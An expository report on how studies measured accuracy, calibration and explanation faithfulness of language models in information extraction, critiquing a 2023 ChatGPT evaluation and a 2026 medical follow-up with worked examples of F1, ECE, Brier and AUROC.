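# Accuracy, calibration and faithful explanation in information extraction by language models: what evaluations measured and what they missed

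## Extraction, confidence and explanation: the terms and the measures

Information extraction turns free text into structured records, such as the names in a document, the relations between them, and the events described. Knowledge graphs and question-answering systems depend on these records. Until a few years ago, researchers usually trained a separate system for each kind of record. Many now use large language models, which write the records in reply to an instruction and, on request, add a confidence score and a reason for each one. An evaluation can therefore test whether the records are correct, whether the confidence scores match how often they are correct, and whether the stated reason is what led the model to produce the record. Each of these needs a different measure, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the others.

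### The tasks

Five common tasks would return the following from the invented sentence *In March the ferry operator Tarnwick Lines hired Elena Sorin as chief engineer in Aarhus.*

| Task | What the system gets besides the sentence | What it should return |
|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | the phrase "Elena Sorin" | person |
| Named entity recognition | no phrases | Tarnwick Lines: organization; Elena Sorin: person; Aarhus: location |
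| Relation classification | the pair "Elena Sorin" and "Tarnwick Lines" | works for |
| Relation extraction | no phrases | (Elena Sorin, works for, Tarnwick Lines) |
| Event extraction | no phrases | trigger: hired; type: start of a job; employee: Elena Sorin; employer: Tarnwick Lines; position: chief engineer; place: Aarhus; time: March |

In most tests the system also gets a list of the types it may use. The tasks differ in how much the system has to find for itself. In entity typing, it is given the phrase and only has to label it. In relation extraction, it has to find the phrases too, so if it gets the boundaries of "Tarnwick Lines" wrong, it gets no credit for the relation either. Event extraction combines event detection, in which the system finds the trigger (the word that most clearly expresses the event) and names the event's type, with argument extraction, in which it finds the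 participants and their roles.

Papers define these tasks differently. In their survey *Large Language Models for Generative Information Extraction*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) distinguish a version of relation extraction that asks for the relation and the two phrases from a strict version that also asks for the type of each phrase. A system that mistook Tarnwick Lines for a place would fail the strict version but could still pass the other, so two scores for "relation extraction" may come from tests of quite different difficulty. *An Empirical Study on Information Extraction using Large Language Models* (2024) uses 14 sub-tasks, some of them about opinions in reviews.

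### Fine-tuned and prompted models

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) set out what became the standard recipe for a trained extractor. BERT, a language model from Google, first learns from unlabelled text by guessing hidden words. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, engineers add one output layer and continue training all of the model's parameters on labelled examples of a single task. For named entity recognition, the output layer picks a tag for each word from a fixed list. In CoNLL-2003, a widely used benchmark of news stories, "Tarnwick" and "Lines" would each get the tag I-ORG, for a word inside an organization's name, and "hired" would get O, for outside.

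Fine-tuning takes a lot of labeling work. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, 2003) describes an English training set of 14,987 sentences, in which annotators marked about 23,500 names by hand. Another task needs another set of labels and another fine-tuned copy of the model.

A prompted model skips the second stage. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put instructions in the input of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, without changing those parameters. They called the setting zero-shot if the input contained only an instruction, one-shot if it also contained one worked example, and few-shot if it contained several, typically 10 to 100. For the Tarnwick sentence, a zero-shot prompt might define the entity types, ask for a list of names with their types, and end with the sentence.

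The model then writes its list one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If X is the text, P the prompt and Y = y₁, …, yₘ the output, the probability of the whole output is, as Xu and colleagues write it, a product:

p(Y | X, P) = p(y₁ | X, P) × p(y₂ | X, P, y₁) × … × p(yₘ | X, P, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

A tagger can only attach labels from a fixed list to words in the sentence. A prompted model writes its answer freely, so it can also misspell a name such as Sorin, add a company that is not in the text, or invent a type outside the list. Before scoring the output, an evaluator must decide which of its strings correspond to which reference items.

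### Counting correct extractions

Scoring starts from reference annotations, the human-made answers that many papers call gold labels. Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder define precision as the percentage of extracted names that are correct, and recall as the percentage of names in the corpus that the system found. They count a name as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

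F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reference for the Tarnwick sentence has three names. Suppose a model returns four items: "Elena Sorin" as a person, "Aarhus" as a location, "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines" as an organization, and "chief engineer" as a person. Two of the four match exactly, so precision is 2/4 = 0.50, recall is 2/3 = 0.67, and F1 is 0.57. The error in the company name counts twice, because "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines" is a wrong extraction and "Tarnwick Lines" is missed. A softer rule that accepted overlapping phrases would raise F1 to 0.86.

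The harmonic mean of precision and recall stays close to the lower of the two, so a system cannot get a high F1 by returning only its safest answers. If the model had returned only "Elena Sorin", its precision would have been perfect but its F1 only 0.50.

Xu and colleagues collected F1 scores, in percent, on CoNLL-2003. Prompted models scored from 74.5, for GPT-3.5-turbo without examples, to 90.9, for text-davinci-003 with examples. Fine-tuned models scored between 91.7 and 96.8. Those two prompted models are OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023, far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the comparison describes early prompting. The prompted results also varied by method. Three methods that gave examples to GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 or text-davinci-003 scored between 83 and 85, while a fourth, which added a step to check the model's own answers, reached 90.9 with text-davinci-003, the oldest of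 the three models.

### Calibration

A confidence score for an extraction can be obtained in several ways. The model can give a number when asked how sure it is (stated confidence). A program can read off the probabilities of the tokens that make up the item (token probability). Someone can also run the same prompt ten times and count the runs in which the item appears, so that nine appearances give 0.9 (resampling agreement). The measures below work with any of these scores because they need only a number between 0 and 1 for each extraction and a verdict on whether the extraction was correct.

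Calibration is the match between the two. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Since few items share exactly the same confidence, researchers sort them into bins of similar confidence, usually of equal width, and compare averages. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each bin:

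ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin Bₘ, acc(Bₘ) the share of those that are correct, and conf(Bₘ) their mean confidence. Ten invented extractions will do as an example:

| Confidence | Extractions | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.20.

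ECE can never be smaller than the plain gap between mean confidence and overall accuracy. Write cᵢ for the confidence of item i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the item is correct and 0 if not. The size of a bin cancels against the averages inside it, which leaves the form that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses:

ECE = Σₘ |(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − cᵢ)|, with the inner sum over the items in bin Bₘ

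A sum of absolute values is at least as large as the absolute value of the sum. Taking the absolute value only once, after adding up all the bins, gives |accuracy − mean confidence|, and so

ECE ≥ |accuracy − mean confidence|

In the example, mean confidence is 0.78 and accuracy is 0.70. The gap between them is 0.08, but the ECE is 0.20. The gap is smaller because the 0.9 group is overconfident and the 0.6 group is underconfident, and these errors partly cancel in the overall averages. If every bin is overconfident, or every bin is underconfident, the errors don't cancel and the gap equals the ECE. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports such a case. The released version of the Laya model had a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767, and every bin was underconfident. The ECE equalled the gap, 0.214, under every binning scheme tried.

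Readers can use the bound to check published tables quickly. If a model averages 0.80 confidence and 0.30 accuracy on a set of extractions, its ECE on that set is at least 0.50. If a table reports a smaller ECE, either there is an error or the numbers come from different sets of items.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out inside a bin. In a small example from *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, a model gives confidence 0.25 to half its items and 0.75 to the rest, while every item has an even chance of being correct. The true calibration error is 0.25, but the measured error is 0 if all the items go in one bin. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that binning can only hide miscalibration, and adds that with many narrow bins, each holds few items and noise dominates the measurement. Collecting more data does not by itself solve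 this problem. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a sample can certify that binned ECE is low without any assumptions about the data, but no such certificate exists for the unbinned error when confidence varies continuously.

ECE weights bins by size, so it can also stay low when confidence is badly wrong for a few items. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to decide whether two database entries describe the same thing. On one set of product listings the ECE was 0.019, yet the gap in the worst bin averaged 0.93 over five runs. Nearly all predictions were close to 0 or 1, so the bins in between had little effect on the ECE. The worst-bin gap can also mislead, because a bin with few predictions can show a huge gap by chance. Guo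 and colleagues found the measure very sensitive to how they drew the bins.

### What a low ECE leaves out

A model that assigns 85% confidence to every extraction and is right 85% of the time has an ECE of exactly zero, because all its items fall in one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Yet its confidence is useless for finding errors, because wrong extractions get the same score as right ones. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that such a flat profile is perfectly calibrated with any number of bins, so finer bins would not reveal the problem. Although a high ECE reliably indicates a problem, a low ECE is therefore only weak evidence that a model's confidence is useful.

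The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The ten extractions in the table above score 0.25, the same as a model would get by giving every item 50% confidence. Unlike ECE, the Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes in explaining its choice of measures, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability of each item.

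The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy, which makes it awkward for comparing models. For a model with constant confidence q and accuracy a, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the score as q² + a(1 − 2q). A model with 85% confidence and 85% accuracy scores 0.1275. If its accuracy rises to 95% while its confidence stays the same, its Brier score improves to 0.0575, although its ECE rises from 0 to 0.10. In both cases, the constant confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A better Brier score may therefore reflect only more accurate extraction.

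Ranking measures test for that missing ability directly. The usual one is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct extraction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking scores 1, and the constant 85% model scores 0.5 because every pair ties. The ten extractions give 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong extraction. The correct one has higher confidence in 4 pairs, lower confidence in 6, and the same confidence in 11, so the AUROC is (4 + 5.5)/21 = 0.45, slightly worse than chance.

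AUROC measures how well confidence scores rank correct extractions above wrong ones, but unlike ECE, it does not measure calibration. Martin-Maroto and colleagues show that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged. A model that gives 0.99 to its correct extractions and 0.98 to its wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, even if half of its extractions are wrong.

Poor calibration is often the easier of the two faults to repair. Guo and colleagues divided a network's raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out labelled data, a method they named temperature scaling. This cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any predicted label. Such rescaling needs labelled examples, and it cannot create an ordering that the scores lack. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 85%, rescaling cannot show which answers are wrong.

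A risk–coverage curve shows how well confidence ranks extractions when a user accepts only those above a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) defines coverage as the share of cases accepted and risk as the error rate among them. The curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold moves. If confidence is useful, risk falls as the threshold rises. In the ten-item example, accepting everything gives a risk of 30%, but accepting only the items at 0.9 cuts coverage to 60% and raises risk to 33%.

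All of these measures can overlook items that a model fails to extract, a limit that matters more in extraction than in the classification problems they were made for. A classifier gives an answer for every input, but an extractor can return any number of items, and those it leaves out have no confidence score. If a model returns only "Elena Sorin" from the Tarnwick sentence, with 100% confidence, its ECE and Brier score are both zero, even though it missed two of the three names. Coverage does not reveal the omissions either when researchers compute it as a share of the model's own extractions. Only recall accounts for the missing names, and computing it requires a reference that contains them.

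Calibration also depends on the matching rule. If the model assigns 95% confidence to "ferry operator Tarnwick Lines", exact match counts the answer as a confident error, while a rule that accepts overlap counts it as correct and the high confidence as justified.

### Three properties of an explanation

Suppose a model reads the sentence "Tarnwick Lines hired Elena Sorin as chief engineer" and returns the relation (Elena Sorin, works for, Tarnwick Lines), explaining that she works for the company because it hired her. The explanation is grounded, since the sentence supports it, and plausible, since a reader would find it convincing. But suppose the model returns "works for" whenever a person and a company occur in the same sentence. It would have returned the same relation from "Tarnwick Lines sued Elena Sorin in Aarhus". The hiring then played no part in the answer, so the explanation is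 not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what led the model to its answer.

An explanation can also be faithful without being grounded in the sentence. For example, a model might take the relation from something it memorized in training and give that as its reason.

This report takes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about how researchers evaluate explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Usage varies a good deal. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Information Extraction Capabilities* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used "faithfulness" to mean agreement with the input text, which is groundedness.

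Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot test faithfulness. Judges need the explanation because they do not know how the model reached its answer, so they can only rate how reasonable the explanation looks. Reference annotations do not help either, because they record what a model should have done, whereas a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to account for the error. In the Tarnwick example, experts who were shown the correct relation would always approve the explanation.

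Useful explanations can also be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the system decided. The harm can be serious when someone relies on the explanation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached reason for the model's real one. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in such a case.

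The remaining option is to test the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one test that deletes the words an explanation marks as important and checks whether the decision changes, and another that compares explanations across similar inputs that get similar answers. Each test rests on an assumption they do not vouch for, such as that different parts of the input contribute independently. One counterexample shows that a method is not always faithful, but proving that it always is would require checking nearly every input. Because an explanation simplifies what the model did, Jacovi and Goldberg expect a determined search to find a counterexample for nearly any method. They therefore call for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or kind of input, so that researchers can judge when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

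## The 2023 evaluation of ChatGPT and its medical repeat

Li and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, tested ChatGPT's extractions, confidence and explanations together less than five months after its public release. They concluded that it extracted poorly when it had to choose from a fixed list of labels and well when it could name its own. They also found it overconfident, and judged its explanations to be high-quality and true to the text. The poor scores with a fixed list hold up well, but the other conclusions depend heavily on how the study scored the answers and which answers the experts never rated.

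### Fifteen items for each answer

The study covered seven tasks: entity typing, named entity recognition, relation classification, relation extraction, event detection, argument extraction and event extraction. Each task had two datasets. The most important below are BBN for entity typing, CoNLL-2003 for named entity recognition, SemEval-2010 (which has ten labels) for relation classification, ACE05-R for relation extraction, and ACE05-E for the three event tasks.

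Li and colleagues recorded 15 items, ten from ChatGPT and five from domain experts. ChatGPT gave a label without a list of labels to choose from, and its best label, best three and best five from a list. Both with and without the list, it also gave its confidence, a reason, and a judgment of whether that reason was reasonable. The experts judged whether the label given without a list was reasonable, whether each of the two reasons was reasonable, and whether each reason was fictitious.

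Li and colleagues printed only one prompt, which is for event detection. It contains a task description, a list of 33 event types, and a sentence about Vladimir Putin's talks in Saint Petersburg with Jacques Chirac and Gerhard Schroeder. It asks for nine fields per event, all in a single reply, including, in this order, the trigger word, the event type, a confidence from 0 to 100, a reason, and a judgment of whether that reason is reasonable (1) or unreasonable (0). A model that follows this order writes the event type and the confidence before the reason.

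The F1 scores cover whole test sets, which range from 403 to 23,542 items. For the expert ratings, the researchers drew random samples but reported their sizes inconsistently. They give the total as "nearly 3,000", but the counts they list for seven datasets sum to 2,234. Those counts range from 66 for ACE05-R to 552 for event extraction, while two footnotes put the samples at around 200 each. Three experts voted on the answers. The study does not report how often they agreed, so readers cannot tell unanimous verdicts from two-to-one verdicts.

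### Extraction with a list of labels

With the list, ChatGPT fell far behind fine-tuned models on nearly everything. These are F1 scores in percent:

| Task | Dataset | BERT | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity typing | BBN | 80.3 | 85.6 |
| Named entity recognition | CoNLL-2003 | 92.8 | 67.2 |
| Relation classification | TACRED | 72.7 | 20.3 |
| Relation classification | SemEval-2010 | 89.1 | 42.5 |
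| Relation extraction (relations) | ACE05-R | 63.7 | 4.5 |
| Event detection | ACE05-E | 71.8 | 17.1 |
| Argument extraction | ACE05-E | 65.3 | 28.9 |
| Event extraction (arguments) | ACE05-E | 51.0 | 7.3 |

ChatGPT beat the best published trained system only on entity typing, the simplest of the tasks. It did so on both datasets, scoring 85.6 to 82.2 on BBN and 73.4 to 72.1 on OntoNotes.

Unlike BERT, ChatGPT was not fine-tuned on these datasets, so its scores reflect one short prompt and one model from early 2023, whose version the study does not give. Other researchers had reported better results at the time. Li and colleagues suggest that those studies used small random samples, or long prompts with many label descriptions. The prompt does matter, since Xu and colleagues list a CoNLL-2003 score about seven points higher for GPT-3.5-turbo without examples. That difference is small next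 to the 50-point gap between ChatGPT and BERT on TACRED.

The researchers also asked whether ChatGPT could advise users by offering a short list of candidate labels. On SemEval, the correct label was its first choice 42.5% of the time and among its top five 76.0% of the time. But SemEval has only ten labels, so keeping ChatGPT's first choice and drawing four more at random from the remaining nine would have included the correct label 68% of the time. ChatGPT's extra candidates were therefore eight points better than random ones, much less than the full 33.5-point rise from first choice to top five.

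### Extraction without the list

When Li and colleagues removed the label list, the share of answers they counted as correct rose on every task. It rose from 43.3% to 84.3% on SemEval, from 17.3% to 65.3% on argument extraction, and from 4.9% to 28.8% on event extraction. They called the results inspiring and inferred that ChatGPT could produce reliable factual knowledge in this setting.

The scoring changed at the same time. When the model had the list, a program compared each answer with the reference label. Without the list, the three experts voted on whether the answer was reasonable given the text and background knowledge, and it did not have to match the reference. If the reference relation between Elena Sorin and Tarnwick Lines is "works for" and a model picks "member of" from the list, the program marks it wrong. Without the list, the model might give the same answer and an expert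 could well accept it, so the score would rise even though the answer had not changed.

The 41-point rise on SemEval therefore mixes two effects, and readers cannot separate them using the published figures. The researchers could have done so by having the experts also vote on the answers chosen from the list, or by having someone match the free answers to the ten labels. Expert voting may also be lenient on tasks where the model has to find the items itself, because experts who judge only the returned items cannot penalize missing ones. Soft matching rules and faulty reference annotations raise similar problems. Approval by readers is a legitimate standard for some uses, but its scores cannot be compared point for point with exact-match scores.

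### How much of the calibration error is accuracy

Li and colleagues separated the confidence scores of correct and incorrect predictions and computed ECE with 50 equal bins. ChatGPT's confidence was the number it wrote when asked, and BERT's was the probability it computed for its label.

| Dataset | ChatGPT, right | ChatGPT, wrong | ChatGPT, ECE | BERT, right | BERT, wrong | BERT, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
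| BBN | 0.888 | 0.828 | 0.026 | 0.971 | 0.904 | 0.012 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 0.864 | 0.785 | 0.204 | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.052 |
| SemEval-2010 | 0.868 | 0.839 | 0.460 | 0.983 | 0.871 | 0.023 |
| ACE05-R | 0.760 | 0.764 | 0.745 | 0.995 | 0.883 | 0.020 |
| Event detection | 0.852 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 0.882 | 0.770 | 0.161 |
| Argument extraction | 0.956 | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.525 | 0.154 |
| Event extraction | 0.845 | 0.764 | 0.699 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 0.211 |

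Most of the ECE column follows from the extraction scores, so little of it measures how well ChatGPT judges its own reliability. ECE can't be lower than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. On SemEval, ChatGPT was right 42.5% of the time, with a mean confidence of 0.868 when right and 0.839 when wrong. Its overall mean confidence was therefore 0.425 × 0.868 + 0.575 × 0.839 = 0.851. The gap is 0.851 − 0.425 = 0.426, or 93% of the reported ECE of 0.460. The remaining 0.034 comes from bins where the errors point in opposite directions, and some of it may be noise from bins with few examples.

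The same calculation for BBN gives a mean confidence of 0.879 and a gap of 0.023, against an ECE of 0.026. Accuracy was 43 points lower on SemEval than on BBN, but mean confidence was less than three points lower. ChatGPT's stated confidence was in the eighties for both, and its calibration looks excellent on BBN because accuracy there happened to be in the eighties too. If it had given 0.88 for every BBN item, its ECE would have been 0.024, slightly better than the actual 0.026. A narrow range of confidence was typical of ChatGPT at the time. *ChatGPT Prompting Cannot Estimate Predictive Uncertainty in High-Resource Languages* (2023) found that ChatGPT never stated a confidence below 50% in a sentiment test in several languages.

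For the harder tasks the published accuracy is less clear, but the argument also works in reverse. ECE has a ceiling as well as a floor: it cannot exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 or 0). Let a be the accuracy, c₁ the mean confidence when right and c₀ the mean confidence when wrong. If the model is overconfident on average, then

c₀ − a(1 + c₀ − c₁) ≤ ECE ≤ c₀ − a(c₁ + c₀ − 1)

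For ACE05-R this becomes 0.764 − 1.004a ≤ 0.745 ≤ 0.764 − 0.524a, so between 2% and 4% of the predictions were correct. The same calculation gives 9% to 14% for event detection, 22% to 24% for argument extraction, and 7% to 11% for event extraction. Someone who knew only the confidence averages and the ECE could thus recover the accuracy on these four tasks to within five points. (For the sample of 66 from ACE05-R, Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 14.9%, far outside the range. Either they scored the sample by another rule or it was unusually easy.)

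It is still fair to call ChatGPT overconfident, since a user who reads 85% confidence and gets a correct relation 43% of the time has been misled. But the ECE adds little to what F1 had already shown. A later model could get a much better ECE by extracting relations more accurately, even if it still reported 85% confidence for every answer.

### The comparison with BERT

When ChatGPT was wrong, it was less confident than BERT on five of the seven datasets. On SemEval, its average confidence in wrong answers was 0.839, compared with 0.871 for BERT. ChatGPT was more confident in its wrong answers than BERT only in argument extraction and event extraction. BERT's ECE was lower mainly because BERT was wrong less often.

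Some of BERT's reported figures are inconsistent with each other. On BBN, its mean confidence must be between 0.904 and 0.971, whatever its accuracy. If it was right about 80% of the time, as its F1 of 80.3 suggests, its ECE must be at least 0.10, but the study reports 0.012, which would require an accuracy of at least 95%. The figures for SemEval and ACE05-R have the same problem. Li and colleagues took some of the baseline F1 scores from other papers, so most likely the F1 and the ECE belong to different BERT models or count different things. On SemEval the discrepancy hardly matters, because the corrected minimum of 0.08 is still far below ChatGPT's 0.460. On BBN it could reverse the order, because a BERT model with that F1 and that confidence would be worse calibrated than ChatGPT.

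The difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers is more informative, because it affects whether a user could find the errors. This difference was larger for BERT than for ChatGPT on six of the seven datasets. On SemEval, ChatGPT's confidence averaged 0.029 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, compared with 0.112 for BERT. On ACE05-R, ChatGPT was slightly more confident when it was wrong. Li and colleagues interpreted the results more favourably, describing the gap as significant and saying that users should check answers with low confidence. That seems reasonable for event detection, where the difference was 0.115, but hard to defend for SemEval. Averages also do not show how well the scores rank individual answers, and a stated number is only one possible source of a confidence score, often not the best.

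Newer models still state far too much confidence on some tests. *MSQA* (2026), a benchmark of short factual questions from many cultures, found that most models were between 20% and 50% accurate even where they reported more than 90% confidence. ECE was 34.1% for GPT-5.2-high, 39.1% for Gemini-3.1-Pro and 68.2% for Qwen3-Next. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs, which, like the *MSQA* questions, did not involve extraction. It found that none of the models was well calibrated. Calibration tended to improve with accuracy, but the correlation was far from perfect, which suggests that the two are somewhat less closely linked than before.

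### Reasons for correct answers only

With the label list, the experts accepted at least 90% of ChatGPT's reasons on five of the seven datasets. They accepted 74.1% in argument extraction and 47.1% in event extraction. Li and colleagues called the explanations high-quality and trustworthy, which overstates the result for event extraction.

The experts rated a reason only if the prediction was correct, because the researchers considered it "less valuable" to evaluate reasons for wrong predictions. This removed most of the sample on the hard tasks. The study does not say how many reasons the experts rated, but multiplying the sample sizes by the accuracies yields whole numbers that fit, or nearly fit, the percentages on four datasets. The counts of correct predictions and accepted reasons below are derived this way. The intervals are exact 95% binomial intervals and assume a random sample.

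| Dataset | Sampled | Correct | Reasons accepted | Share accepted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2010 | 400 | 173 | 173 | 100% | 98% to 100% |
| ACE05-R | 66 | 10 | 9 | 90.0% | 55% to 99.7% |
| Event detection | 218 | 27 | 26 | 96.3% | 81% to 99.9% |
| Argument extraction | 313 | 54 | 40 | 74.1% | 60% to 85% |

The 90.0% for ACE05-R was probably calculated from ten reasons, so one more rejection would have lowered it to 80%. For BBN, CoNLL-2003 and event extraction, no whole number of accepted reasons matches the reported percentage. For example, an accuracy of 4.9% on 552 items means 27 correct answers, and no whole number out of 27 gives 47.1%.

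Leaving out the wrong answers changes what the percentage describes. This is a bigger problem than the small samples, which a larger study could fix. In event detection, the 96.3% figure covers ChatGPT's explanations for only about one prediction in eight. No one rated the explanations for the other seven, but users read those too because they don't know which predictions are right.

An older experiment shows how large the effect can be. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, checked explanations for right and wrong answers alike. They used 250 synthetic questions of the kind "Who hangs out with a student?", each with a short list of facts about who knows whom and who does what. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, gave an answer and then an explanation, and a program checked whether the explanation matched the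 facts. They did the same by hand for 250 harder questions about encyclopedia paragraphs. They published the accuracy, the share of grounded explanations, and how often the two coincided, and from these one can work out the split:

| Questions | All answers | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 52% grounded | 88% | 8% |
| Encyclopedia | 69% grounded | 93% | 41% |

If Ye and Durrett had examined only right answers, they would have reported that about nine in ten explanations were grounded. The models they tested are weak by 2026 standards, and question answering is not extraction, so the effect may differ in size for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's explanations are probably still grounded more often when its answers are right, because an explanation for a right answer can usually quote the text, while one for a wrong answer often has to misstate it.

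This also weakens the case for skipping the wrong predictions. In the synthetic test, Ye and Durrett went through InstructGPT's five best candidate answers and took the first whose explanation matched the facts, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The gain came from using bad explanations to identify wrong answers. An evaluation that discards wrong answers cannot measure whether a model's explanations would help anyone catch its mistakes.

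Raters may also judge a reason more generously when they know the answer is right. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), a study with 136 participants, the correctness of the answer shown strongly affected how people rated an explanation's quality and helpfulness. But *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) found no significant difference in ratings between a model's right and wrong predictions. It also found no evidence that ratings were related to how well people could predict what the model would do, which is a separate reason to be wary of approval rates.

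Even for correct answers, the ratings may depend on the sentence being analyzed. *On The Robustness of ChatGPT Under Input Perturbations For Named Entity Recognition* (2024) reports that the quality of ChatGPT's explanations for the same entity varied considerably when the researchers altered the entity or its context. Including examples in the prompt significantly improved the quality of the explanations.

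### ChatGPT's verdict on its own reasons

When given the label list, ChatGPT rated 100% of its own reasons as reasonable on all seven datasets. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that it was confident in them. They also found a high overlap between its verdicts and the experts', and suggested that ChatGPT may understand explanations much as people do.

If one rater approves everything, the overlap equals the other rater's approval rate. This is why the overlap column in the results matches the experts' column exactly, including the 47.1% for event extraction. A program that printed "1" after every reason would have produced the same overlap. In event extraction, the experts rejected more than half of the reasons, and ChatGPT approved all of the ones they rejected.

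Only one test gave ChatGPT a chance to show that it could tell good reasons from bad ones. In event extraction without the label list, ChatGPT approved 94.0% of its reasons, the experts approved 78.0%, and both approved 74.0%. That overlap is about what chance would produce, since two raters approving independently at those rates would both approve 0.94 × 0.78 = 73% of cases.

The format greatly limited the self-check. In the printed prompt, the verdict is the last field in the same reply as the answer and the reason, so ChatGPT wrote it directly after arguing for its answer. A fairer test would have put the reason into a new conversation, mixed with reasons for wrong answers and reasons that someone had deliberately corrupted. This would have revealed a checker that approved the corrupted reasons too.

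### Agreement with the text

Li and colleagues had the experts judge whether the reasons were true to the text or fictitious, a measure they called faithfulness. They again counted only correct predictions. With the label list, the experts found 90.0% of the reasons true to the text on ACE05-R, 98.3% on BBN, and 100% on the other five datasets. This is good evidence that the reasons given for correct answers were grounded in the text.

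The researchers went further and concluded that ChatGPT's decision-making "primarily relies on the input of the original text". The ratings cannot establish this, because a reason can be grounded in the text without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. ChatGPT could have answered from memory and still pointed to a supporting word in the sentence, and the experts would have given the same rating.

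In event extraction, the experts found none of the reasons fictitious but rejected 53% of them as unreasonable. An explanation can evidently quote the text correctly without supporting the answer, so a high groundedness score does not guarantee that an explanation is reasonable.

### The medical repeat

Nearly three years later, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, applied a similar design to medicine. Their six datasets, in English and Chinese, covered four tasks: finding medical entities, extracting relations, extracting clinical events, and matching doctors' wording to ICD-10 disease codes. They tested gpt-3.5-turbo, which was long outdated by January 2026. Unlike the 2023 study, theirs explained the labels in the prompt and normally included two worked examples.

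| Dataset | BERT, F1 | ChatGPT, F1 | Confidence, right | Confidence, wrong | Reasons accepted, whole sample | Reasons accepted, correct items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShARe13 | 76.5 | 23.5 | 81.4 | 81.1 | 76% | 91% |
| CADEC | 70.3 | 19.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 | 77% | 89% |
| CMeEE-v2 | 66.2 | 39.8 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81% | 93% |
| CMeIE-v2 | 58.6 | 9.9 | 79.6 | 78.9 | 79% | 95% |
| CHIP-CDEE | 62.4 | 26.1 | 79.3 | 79.1 | 76% | 92% |
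| CHIP-CDN | 78.9 | 30.9 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 77% | 88% |

The extraction scores are as poor as those of 2023, despite the examples. Li and Zhu present their result as a departure from earlier work, and cite the 2023 study among those that found "desirable performance". But that study found poor performance for answers from a fixed list, so the two studies agree on this point.

The confidence scores are even less useful than before. Scores for right and wrong extractions differed by no more than 0.8 points out of 100 on any dataset, and on CADEC the wrong ones scored higher. Li and Zhu add that many samples had exactly the same confidence. They rightly conclude that a high score does not make an extraction more likely to be correct. They report no ECE, but the bound gives a rough idea of it. If about 23.5% of the ShARe13 extractions were correct, in line with the F1, the ECE was at least 0.58.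 Here too, the accuracy would account for nearly all of the ECE.

Li and Zhu improved on the original evaluation by sending each input to the model five times and reporting how much F1 varied. The standard deviation was 0.8 to 2.1 points, compared with 0.1 to 0.5 for BERT. This spread is small enough to show that the gap between the model and BERT was not due to chance in a single run. It reveals little about single extractions, however, because two runs can get different items right and still have the same F1. Li and Zhu could have compared the model's stated confidence in each item with how consistently it gave the same answer across the five runs, but they published only the spread in overall scores.

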